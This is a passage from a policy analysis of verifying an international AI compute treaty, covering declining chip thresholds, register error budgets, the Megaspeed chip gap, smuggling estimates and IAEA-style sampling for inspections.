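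| Yearly fall | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (image classifiers, 2012–2019) | 1,930 | 1,150 | 680 |
| Threefold (Scher and colleagues) | 1,083 | 361 | 120 |
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues) | 542 | 90 | 15 |
| Twentyfold (Llama 3.1 alone) | 163 | 8 | Less than 1 |

At sixfold, the threshold would fall below the draft treaty's 16-chip line for unmonitored clusters within three years. The deadlines would shrink too. Even at threefold, a loss of 3,250 chips that can go unnoticed for 86 days today would have to be noticed within 26 days a year from now, and within six days a year later.

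Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure is consistent with this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said most of the year's Claude models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP because of rapid algorithmic progress. He also gave the example of three earlier models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index, so the gains came from later training. These figures are not enough to calculate a rate of decay, because Anthropic did not publish each model's compute.

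According to IT之家, Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, a state without Anthropic's methods would need more chips than Anthropic does. An inspectorate that assumes a capable adversary would still base its number on the best developer's efficiency, because methods leak and a state might steal them.

### Reasons the decay could slow down or speed up

The estimates come from years in which companies kept building larger clusters, and a treaty would stop that. Some improvements help mainly large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one technique saves about 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If much of the measured progress is of this kind, a hidden cluster of 15 chips will not benefit from all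 of it, and the sixfold row is too pessimistic.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version in which capabilities eventually stagnate once compute stops growing. But it also suggests that developers may have found techniques suited to large runs because they were doing large runs. Under a cap, they would have good reason to look for techniques that work on a small scale. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test how the rate varies with scale, so a treaty body should not count on a slowdown.

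Other evidence, however, suggests that the decay could speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research was probably the main cause. METR, an independent evaluator, measured abilities, not compute, but if the decay sped up by as much, two years of decay would happen in one.

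A threshold also need not fall equally fast for every danger. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that some harms depend on a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, and that developers on fixed budgets will eventually reach that level. The paper adds that not all dangerous capabilities work this way, since an old model may become less dangerous in a cyberattack, for example, as defenders get better models. A treaty that also froze the defenders' models would remove much of that protection.

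### Three ways to revise the number

The IAEA has kept its significant quantity for plutonium at 8 kilograms for more than forty years, and critics said the figure was eight times too high. If the correct threshold for chips falls threefold a year, a fixed threshold would be eight times too high in less than two years. If it falls sixfold a year, that would take 14 months. The advantages of a permanent number, such as easy comparison between years and protection from lobbying, do not justify an error that grows this quickly.

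A treaty could schedule the decay in its text, for instance by dividing the threshold by three every January. States could plan for each cut years ahead, and no cut would need a new vote. This keeps much of the SQ's stability, since the rule stays fixed while the number changes. But the right rate is hard to choose. If the computation needed actually falls sixfold a year, a threefold schedule leaves the threshold eight times too high after three years. A schedule also can't account for sudden advances. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which is nearly two years' progress at the threefold rate.

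Their draft instead gives the job to a technical body, which would propose changes. In an emergency, its director-general could immediately lower the limits on training or the permitted size of unmonitored clusters. The body would have evidence for these decisions because it would monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and could see whether models of the same size were becoming more capable.

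An emergency change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Since the council decides by consensus, either country could block a permanent cut by withholding approval. Thirty days is also too short for some changes to have any effect. If the director-general halved the permitted cluster to 8 chips, countries would have to find thousands of small clusters in a month, even though the draft allows them 120 days to register the larger ones. This method is the most exposed of the three to the political pressure that a fixed SQ avoids.

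The remaining option is to revise the threshold when tests show that AI has changed, as Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest. This follows the danger more closely than revising on a fixed schedule, but the revision can come only after someone has built a model that shows the change. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a threshold based on the rate of AI progress. It acknowledges that this threshold is backward-looking and treats it as a minimum that all companies should accept.

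Such tests also raise false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the speed of progress, their method usually detected it within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The IAEA's advisers wanted a false alarm probability of 5%. With a false alarm rate this high, a reported acceleration should lead to a review rather than an automatic cut in the threshold.

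The inspectorate would also need data that companies guard closely. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. An international body with Chinese and American staff would probably meet more resistance than METR did.

A combination looks better than any of the three alone. The treaty could lower the threshold by a fixed factor every year and let the technical body speed this up or slow it down when the evidence justified it. An emergency cut would stay in force unless the council voted to reverse it, so a deadlock would leave the stricter number in place. Powerful states may refuse to give up that much control, but they might accept a version in which the council had to confirm the cut after a year. Inspectors would have had a chance to apply it by then.

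### Slowing the decay itself

The number cannot be lowered indefinitely, because smaller clusters are harder to find and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, which is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes 32,500 chips today. If the number of chips needed for the same capability falls threefold each year, it would drop below 10,000 after 13 months. If it falls sixfold each year, it would do so after eight months.

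For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Monitored training runs could use only techniques from an approved list, and inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that a limit on compute alone lets capabilities keep rising through better algorithms. If restrictions halved the pace of a threefold yearly decay, a threshold of 3,250 chips would fall to about 625 after three years instead of 120, and would reach the 16-chip line in nearly ten years instead of five.

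The first difficulty is verification, because a researcher can have an idea without using any chips. Barnett, who supports some restrictions, says researchers could move to countries that do not cooperate, and governments that keep inspectors out of military data centres would probably keep them out of secret research programmes too. He sees some hope in how few people can advance the field, since others might notice if they disappeared into a secret project. This would no longer help if AI systems could do the research themselves.

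Restrictions might also hide the decay from the people who have to measure it. Today much of the evidence comes from published models and papers. If open research stopped while a secret programme continued, the technical body would think the threshold was steady while it was falling. The AI 2040 project's Plan A instead makes algorithmic advances public. As backslashN describes the reasoning, this is safe as long as inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If the threshold fell rapidly, inspectors would soon no longer be monitoring every such cluster.

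Limiting the computation available for experiments may be more practical than limiting ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Halving research compute would then slow progress by about 27%, and halving the speed of progress would require cutting compute by nearly 80%. These figures depend on exponents that are only one analyst's estimate. Inspectors could enforce a limit on research compute with the chip counts and monitoring they already need, without having to judge which papers a scientist may publish. The limit would do little about experiments small enough to run on 16 chips, which are also the ones most likely to help a small hidden cluster.

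## How large an error in a chip count is normal

A threshold of 3,250 chips is useful only if the discrepancy in an honest country's count is usually smaller than that. The expected discrepancy is zero, but a country with a million chips will almost never get exactly that, so inspectors need to know how large a discrepancy ordinary mistakes can produce.

### Where honest differences come from

When a chip fails, a technician removes it from its server, and the operator may exchange it with the manufacturer for one with a different serial number. If staff add the replacement to the register but forget to remove the original, the register will list a chip that is no longer there. If a technician installs a spare from a storeroom that the register leaves out, inspectors will find an unlisted chip. A chip in transit may be on the sender's books, the receiver's, both or neither. Operators also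 resell old chips and scrap worn-out ones, and may not complete the paperwork until weeks later.

Staff may also count in different units. Nvidia's large rack of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, holds 36 boards with two chips each, and each chip has two pieces of silicon. The same rack can therefore appear in records as 1, 36, 72 or 144 units. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling, counts a Blackwell chip as roughly 2.5 H100s, which makes the rack about 180 H100-equivalents.

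Counting servers is quicker than counting chips, but it makes missing chips easier to hide. The Tom's Hardware article *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that US authorities have uncovered schemes in which companies removed the accelerators from servers after an inspection.

### How often chips fail

The best-known failure figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. In 54 days, faulty chips or faulty chip memory interrupted the work 220 times:

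220 ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9% a year

This probably overstates how many chips leave their servers, because a restart fixes some faults and one chip can fail twice. *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted*, an industry primer from 2026, also gives about 9% for the largest data centres, though it may rely on the same data. It says nearly all the cost falls on Nvidia, whose reserve for failures more than doubled to about $2.81 billion in its 2026 financial year. A reserve that large suggests that many chips go back to the manufacturer, and some will cross a border on the way.

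### An error budget for one million chips

Suppose a country has a million chips, and each year 5% of them need a repair that takes them out of their servers. If staff misrecord 2% of these repairs, the register is wrong by 1,000 chips:

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1,000

An error of 0.5% across the register would be 5,000 chips, which is above the threshold of 3,250. The table also includes scrapping and goods in transit. If 300,000 new chips arrive each year and spend two weeks on the way, as assumed here, about 11,500 are in transit at any time. All the percentages are assumptions, and readers can replace them.

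| Source of error | Chips involved | Difference with ordinary records | Difference with better records | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 50,000 | 1,000 (2%) | 100 (0.2%) | Recording both serial numbers at every swap |
| Scrapping | 30,000 | 1,500 (5%) | 150 (0.5%) | A certificate for each destroyed chip |
| Goods in transit | 11,500 | 11,500 (100%) | 115 (1%) | Matching each dispatch with a receipt |
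| Other errors in the register | 1,000,000 | 5,000 (0.5%) | 500 (0.05%) | Automatic scans of serial numbers |
| Total | | 19,000 | 865 | |

With better records, the total error is well below the threshold for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. It is still more than twice the 325 chips needed for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so under that stricter threshold even a well-run country would often have a gap of at least 325 chips in its count.

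Newer chips make the problem worse because the thresholds are measured in H100-equivalents. If the whole stock were Blackwells, 3,250 H100-equivalents would be only 1,300 chips, or 18 racks. The 1,000 repair errors alone would then come to 2,500 H100-equivalents.

Comparing totals can also make an inaccurate register look accurate. Suppose each of the 5,000 other errors is equally likely to be a listed chip that is missing or an unlisted chip that is present. The errors mostly cancel, so the total is typically off by only about √5,000, or 71 chips, even though about 2,500 listed chips are missing. A state could exploit this by removing listed chips and letting unlisted ones offset them in the total. Inspectors should therefore compare serial numbers and treat each missing chip as a separate case.

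Staff can resolve those differences one by one, for example by looking for a missing chip in the repair shop or finding its delivery note. They can't do this with the measurement error at a plutonium plant. Compliance with a treaty could therefore depend on how many chips are still unexplained after, say, 30 days. If staff resolved 95% of the 19,000 differences in that time, 950 would remain. Honest mistakes should be scattered across sites and models, so 900 missing chips of the newest type from one building would be suspicious even if the national total looked normal.

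Better record-keeping does not help if the state falsifies the records, and scrapping is the most convenient excuse for missing chips. A state could remove 5,000 working chips and report that they had broken and gone to a recycler. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore treats a broken chip as working until it has a certificate of destruction. In the example, inspectors would have to certify the destruction of nearly 600 chips a week. That is a lot of work, but without it a state could take nine times the threshold every year by reporting working chips as scrapped.

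### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

The largest publicly known gap in a chip count concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023 that rents out Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Its customers include the Chinese company Alibaba. US rules permit such rentals as long as the chips are outside China, according to Thairath Online, but sending the chips to China requires a licence.

Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, by November. The figure came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites.

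136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips ≈ 111,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's conversion assumes that 80% of the missing chips are Blackwells. The gap is 37% of the imports and 34 times the 3,250-chip threshold. At 40% utilization, the missing chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in under three days.

Ordinary bookkeeping errors of 0.5% would explain about 680 chips. Other explanations could account for more:

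| Explanation | Chips it could account for | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage in warehouses | Up to 50,000 | A count of the stored chips by serial number |
| Arrival after Nvidia made its catalogue | Up to 17,544 | Dates of visits and deliveries |
| Failure and return to the supplier | Up to about 12,000 | Repair records |
| Customs data that counts a chip twice when it moves between countries | Unknown | Shipping documents |
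| Lawful resale within the region | Unknown | Sales contracts |
| Unlicensed shipment to China | Up to 50,000 | Serial numbers of chips found there |

*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 17,544 chips are Nvidia GB300s, a type of Blackwell, which Megaspeed imported in November 2025. If Nvidia made its catalogue before they arrived, the gap shrinks to 32,456 chips. The allowance for failures is generous because it applies Meta's 9% failure rate to the whole stock for a full year, although Megaspeed had owned most of the chips for only about six months.

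It is unclear what the 86,000 measures. Epoch AI quotes Bloomberg as describing a catalogue of equipment at Megaspeed's sites, whereas Stanciuc describes the 50,000 as a shortfall in Nvidia's count of chips sold through its partners. The gap would resemble material unaccounted for (MUF) if it came from the catalogue, which is a physical inventory, but a sales count is only another record, and a disagreement between two records does not show that any chip has moved.

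The figures also don't match by model. According to *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of Bloomberg's report, more than half of the imports were Blackwells, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand in the data centres. If the 86,000 include only a few thousand Blackwells, about 80,000 must be older chips, but the customs records show fewer than 68,000. Either some imports are missing from the records, or the figures refer to different sites, dates or units. A list by model and serial number would have shown the mismatch at once.

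### The replies and the investigations

Megaspeed says it follows all applicable rules, including US export controls. Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that its visits had confirmed the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. It had also checked warehouses and found no sign of diversion to China, but it would not say whether the chips stored there accounted for the gap.

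"Substantially all" is not good enough for an inspector, because if Nvidia had found 99% of the 136,000, the other 1,360 could still amount to 3,400 H100-equivalents, which is above the threshold. Stanciuc also reports that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they held no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on that.

The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official timeline but no number of missing chips. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, its agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

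Other accounts don't fit this timeline well. The GB300s arrived five months after Nvidia says it stopped sales, though a third party might have supplied them. Nvidia told Bloomberg in November 2025 that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and was told no. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce stopped work on the case after Nvidia's general counsel contacted its agents. In that account, the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause.

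Singapore's police are investigating too. Malaysia's trade ministry said in late 2025 that it had no clear evidence of violations. As of 11 November 2026, nobody had reported charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

Later that month, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwells in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. One system there held 72 chips. Three days later, its Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 (Faisal, *Gigabyte Traces Banned Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in Shanghai*, 2026). Gigabyte did not name the customer, so the system may be unrelated to Megaspeed. Even if it is related,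 72 chips are only 0.14% of the gap.

The trace does show that serial numbers work well once someone has found the hardware but help little before then. Gigabyte took a weekend to trace the system's origin, but by then about a year had passed since the shipment.

These are all allegations under US export controls. No treaty obliged Megaspeed to declare its chips or let inspectors count them, so the gap is not comparable to a finding by the IAEA's Board. Under a treaty with a register, Megaspeed's host countries would have to account for each of the 50,000 chips by serial number, and a general assurance from the manufacturer would not be enough.

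### The world's stock of AI chips

If every country declared its chips, the declarations should add up to all the chips ever made, minus those destroyed, so an independent estimate of the world's stock could be used to check them. The best-known estimate is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database of which companies own the world's AI computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten draw a total of 20.2 million from it, of which 15.7 million belong to named companies, 1.12 million to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to others.

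Some sources report numbers of H100-equivalents as numbers of chips. The New York Times did this in July 2026, in a passage that the newsletter post *Weekly* reproduces. The difference matters to an inspector, who can count only physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The 202,000 left undeclared under Plan A are also H100-equivalents.

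Epoch AI also compares chips by their 8-bit speed, while the treaty calculations above use 16-bit speed. The two methods give about the same result for H100s and Blackwells. But Nvidia's newer Rubin chips count for 2.2 times as much by the 8-bit method as by the 16-bit method, so a treaty body that used Epoch AI's figures without adjusting them would soon have an error in its total.

These numbers are estimates rather than direct counts. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides the company's revenue among chip types and estimates how many chips it represents at likely prices. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the total, or some 12 million H100-equivalents. If the assumed prices are 1% too low, the count is about 1% too high, an error of 120,000 H100-equivalents, or 37 times the threshold. Such errors occur. After Epoch AI fixed a bug that had made its prices too high, the corrected model produced a higher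 count of H100s and H200s than Nvidia had apparently shipped, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions.

The 15.7 million are also less firmly "traced" than Koopmanschap and Barten's wording suggests. Epoch AI infers each large company's share from analysts' figures and capital spending, then assigns the remainder to "other" owners. Its range for Google's own-brand chips is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a spread of 1.4 million, which is more than its estimate for all of China.

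Even when a chip's owner is known, the building that houses it may not be. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has identified facilities holding only 15% of the total, or about 3 million H100-equivalents, though it looked only for large facilities. They guess that further work would leave about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for.

Timing adds more uncertainty. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and the chips may not be running in a data centre until months later. The figures also leave out unsold stock, which can be large. The American think tank IFP cites a reported Nvidia inventory of 700,000 chips in January 2026.

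The total is also growing very fast, by about 3.3 times a year according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. At that rate, the world was adding some 66,000 H100-equivalents a day at the end of 2025:

20.2 million × ln(3.3) ÷ 365 ≈ 66,000

If two countries closed their books one day apart, chips worth several times the threshold could fall between them or appear in both.

### Chips smuggled into China

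The database normally leaves out chips that smugglers have taken into China. Epoch AI estimates these separately, at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The estimate excludes capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China. The supply-side estimate starts with court cases and press investigations that allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure to account for false or overstated allegations, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The other estimate multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, then adds deals that bypass the market, which gives a median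 of 700,000.

The supply-side estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Suppose that 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | 217,000 |
| 80% | 163,000 |

Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of about 25% for chip smuggling, partly because investigators detect about that share of tax evasion. The upper end of its range is 80% in the main text but 60% in a note. Chip smuggling may be easier to detect than tax evasion, since a buyer of tens of thousands of chips is conspicuous, or harder, since it crosses several jurisdictions, and there isn't enough evidence to tell which.

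Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. One is a US indictment that accuses employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other is Megaspeed's gap of 111,000. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips went to China. The estimate is not evidence that they did, because the allegation is one of its inputs.

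The two methods are also not fully independent, because both rely on news reports and five cases appear on both lists. Epoch AI combines the results by averaging simulated values, which it acknowledges narrows the interval and raises the median. If the same reporting errors affect both estimates, the true uncertainty is wider than the published interval.

Other evidence also suggests smuggling but doesn't establish how much. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to identify 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. That is less than 1% of the value of Megaspeed's missing chips. C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly an undercount, and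 investigators have documented only a small part of the suspected smuggling shipment by shipment.

Even if Epoch AI's interval is right, it is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, which is 400 times the threshold.

### What a treaty could start from

An error in the opening inventory carries over into every later comparison of the records with the actual stock, and estimates of the world's stock are far too rough to use as an opening inventory. They could reveal an error of a million chips in a country's declaration, but not an error of 3,250.

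A treaty would do better to begin with serial numbers. Each country would list its chips as of one common date, and inspectors would check the lists against the hardware. Manufacturers would separately list every chip they had made, which is practical because there are so few manufacturers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. A complete list would also have to include chips made by China's own producers, above all Huawei.

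Every serial number would then be in one of three categories. With invented figures, the opening balance might look like this:

| Category | Chips |
|---|---|
| Made, according to manufacturers | 20,000,000 |
| Declared by a country and verified | 19,000,000 |
| Destroyed, with a certificate | 300,000 |
| Unlocated | 700,000 |

The treaty should keep the unlocated chips in the accounts, because inspectors who later find one can use its serial number to trace the first buyer, as Gigabyte did with the server in Shanghai. But it should count these chips separately from later losses. Otherwise every country would start far above the threshold, and a new loss of 3,250 chips would go unnoticed among the 700,000 already unlocated.

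A country might refuse to declare smuggled chips for fear of the consequences. An amnesty for chips declared by the opening date would help, though the United States would have to leave violations of its export controls unpunished. According to Epoch AI, selling the controlled chips is not illegal within China, so their owners have less reason to hide them from their own government. But Beijing might not pass the information on.

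A hidden stock of chips would become more dangerous with time, even as some of the chips wore out. The 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's central estimate are about 200 times the 3,250-chip threshold. If 9% of them failed within a year and better algorithms cut the threshold to 1,083, the remaining 600,000 would be about 555 times the threshold. Waiting for hidden chips to wear out would therefore not make up for an error in the opening balance.

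New chips are much easier to account for, because inspectors can record them at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if a treaty tracks all new production, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when a country joins, since none can be added later. Tracking should start before the count of old chips, because each day's delay currently leaves tens of thousands of H100-equivalents unrecorded. If the world's stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of its computing capacity would have a complete record after one year. If the treaty also capped production, reaching that share would take longer, because the uncertain old stock would remain a larger part of the total.

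## Planning inspections to meet the chip threshold

Reading a million serial numbers every quarter would take many inspectors, but they can detect a loss of 3,250 chips by checking a small random sample. The IAEA samples fuel assemblies and drums this way, and its formula works equally well for chips.

### How many chips to check

Suppose a register lists *N* chips, *d* of them are missing or fake, and inspectors choose *n* at random. Each missing chip has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all of them stay out is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. If inspectors accept a chance β of overlooking the whole loss, they need

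*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

rounded up to a whole number. The same formula gave the 44% of containers that inspectors had to check in the plutonium store described earlier.

The IAEA's glossary lists three common levels of detection probability: 20% (low), 50% (medium) and 90% (high). For 100,000 declared chips, they require these samples:

| Missing chips | Checks for 20% | Checks for 50% | Checks for 90% |
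|---|---|---|---|
| 3,250 | 7 | 22 | 71 |
| 325 | 69 | 214 | 706 |
| 16 | 1,385 | 4,240 | 13,404 |

At the 90% level, the sample is about 2.3 × *N*/*d* unless *d* is very small. Inspectors need about ten times as many checks if the threshold is ten times lower or the stock is ten times larger.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that nobody would have to audit every chip, because a frontier training run needs so many that random audits would probably catch a diversion. This argument holds for a loss of 3,250 chips but is much weaker for 16, the draft treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster, because inspectors would have to check more than one chip in eight.

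Inspectors must also choose the chips at random from the whole register. If a state has removed whole racks, checking 71 chips from a single rack will reveal little more than checking one, and inspectors will have only about a 3% chance of noticing the removal.

With sampling, the schedule proposed earlier requires fairly few checks. For a stock of 100,000 chips, inspectors could make 71 checks every 12 weeks instead of a full count. The partial check for 10,000 missing chips every three weeks would take 24, and the quick check for 30,000 every five days would take only 8. The whole schedule would require about 1,300 checks a year.

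Inspectors can also spread a sample over time. Six random checks a week add up to 72 in 12 weeks, which gives the same 90% chance of catching a loss of 3,250 chips at the start of that period, and an 18% chance of catching it in the first week. But someone has to visit every week unless the checks are remote.

### One site or the whole state

Now suppose a country has 50 data centres with 20,000 chips each, and has taken 65 chips from each of them, or 3,250 in all. The size of the sample depends on whether inspectors want to detect the loss at every site or only somewhere in the country:

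| Goal | Checks per site | Checks in total | Chance of noticing the loss at a given site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection at each site | 697 | 34,850 | 90% |
| 90% detection in the country as a whole | 15 | 750 | 5% |

The national goal works just as well when a state takes all the missing chips from one place. If inspectors check the same fraction of chips at every site, they are equally likely to detect that 3,250 chips are missing whether the chips came from one building or fifty.

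That would not be true if inspectors made all their checks at one randomly chosen site. With only 697 checks, they would still have a 90% chance of catching a theft spread evenly over the country. But a state that took all 3,250 chips from one building would escape detection about 98% of the time. As with plutonium, inspectors need a plan that works against every pattern of theft.

Under the goal that needs a smaller sample, inspectors learn very little about any single site. In this example they would find two or three missing chips on average, and most of the 50 sites would look clean even though every one had lost chips. An honest company could not use the result to prove that its data centre had lost no chips, and a government trying to find out which company had sold its chips would need a much larger sample.

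The national goal also assumes that inspectors can enter every site. If a government keeps them out of one building, they cannot account for the 20,000 chips inside it, six times the threshold, by checking the other 49.

A reasonable compromise would be to make 15 checks at every site and the full 697 at two sites chosen at random each quarter. This would take about 2,100 checks a quarter, or 6% of the number required by the site-by-site goal. Each data centre would have a thorough inspection about once every six years on average, and its operator would not know the timing in advance.

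### Fake chips and borrowed chips

The calculation so far assumes that inspectors recognise every fake chip they check. The IAEA calls the chance of recognising a false item when checking it the identification probability, and keeps it separate from the chance that the sample contains one. If checking a fake exposes it with probability *q*, the sample must be 1/*q* times as large. With *q* at 50%, inspectors would need 142 checks instead of 71.

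A larger sample helps only if the check can detect some of the fakes. If a state makes all the fakes the same way and the check cannot distinguish them from real chips, inspectors will miss every one, however many chips they examine.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how the accused in the Supermicro smuggling case allegedly used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already gone to China. The paper recommends that inspectors check that equipment works and look for signs of tampering on the labels.

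A stronger check is to verify a running chip's identity using a cryptographic key built into it. Because this takes longer, Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening the chips by serial number and using the key to confirm the result. The IAEA divides its samples in a similar way, using its most precise measurements on as few as possible. But if inspectors cannot trust the labels at all, only the chips that pass the stronger check count towards the 71.

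A state could also show the same chips to inspectors at two different sites. The IAEA guards against similar borrowing of nuclear material by inspecting several facilities at once, or by arriving at short notice on random dates. Serial numbers make borrowing chips harder, because inspectors can ask to see a particular chip, and one from another site will have the wrong number unless someone has relabelled it.

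The operator should submit its register before it knows that an inspection is coming, and inspectors should choose their sample only when they arrive. For routine inspections of plutonium plants, the IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice. In many countries, that would be long enough to drive chips from one data centre to another.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose having owners send chips to the inspectors. An owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. They argue that this would add only a small fraction to the replacements that data centres already make, since one American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 processors a year.

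At that rate, a stock of 100,000 chips has 450 replacements a year, and 71 requests every quarter would add 284, which is not a small fraction. However, the rate is based on only about five replacements a year at one centre, and Meta's failure figures point to a higher one. If 5% of chips need a repair each year, as assumed earlier, the requests would add only 6% to the number of repairs. A threshold of 325 chips would require over 2,800 requests a year, which would be a substantial burden at either rate.

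### The false-alarm load

If inspectors count the chips at 500 sites four times a year, and each count has a 1% false alarm probability, they will average 20 false alarms a year even if nobody cheats. To average one a year, they would need a false alarm probability of 0.05% per count.

Investigating the alarms could take more work than the routine inspections. At 15 checks per site, the 500 sites require 30,000 routine checks a year. Responding to each of 20 alarms with a full count of 20,000 chips would require 400,000 checks. The IAEA's sampling plans include a less laborious response, drawing a further sample when the first one reveals a defect.

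Testing whole countries instead of single sites also reduces false alarms. If the 500 sites belong to ten countries, and inspectors combine each country's results into one test, they make 40 tests a year instead of 2,000. With the same 1% chance of a false alarm in each test, they would have one about every two and a half years.

However, clerical errors make a 1% false alarm probability hard to achieve. Under the sample-size formula, a single missing chip counts as proof of a loss, but even the well-run country described earlier had 865 errors in a register of a million chips. If all of these were listed chips that nobody could find, a sample of 750 would include at least one almost half the time.

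Inspectors could allow for ordinary mistakes by taking a larger sample and tolerating a few missing chips. Suppose they check 2,600 chips, or 52 per site, and raise an alarm only if at least seven are missing. An honest country would have about two chips missing from the sample on average, and would set off the alarm 0.8% of the time. A country that had taken 3,250 chips, in addition to making ordinary mistakes, would have about 11 missing, and inspectors would catch it 91% of the time. This plan requires about three and a half times as many checks as one that doesn't allow for mistakes.

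The alternative is to keep the sample at 750 and give staff time to explain each gap. If they can resolve 95% of the errors within 30 days, the chance that the sample contains an unexplained error falls to about 3%. This costs less, but it uses 30 of the 86 days inspectors have to notice a loss of 3,250 chips.

### Shavit's proposal and what came later

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed randomly sampling declared AI chips, both to confirm that they were still there and to catch forbidden training runs on them. Each chip would record a digital fingerprint of its part of the model at random moments, on average once every ten days. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips for tampering and read their fingerprints, and the developer would have to produce training records that matched. A single chip with a fingerprint from a forbidden run could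 expose the developer.

His formula is much like the IAEA's, but it uses the share of chips taking part in the run instead of the share missing. The identification probability is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one fingerprint during the inspection period. For a 30-day period, this is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%.

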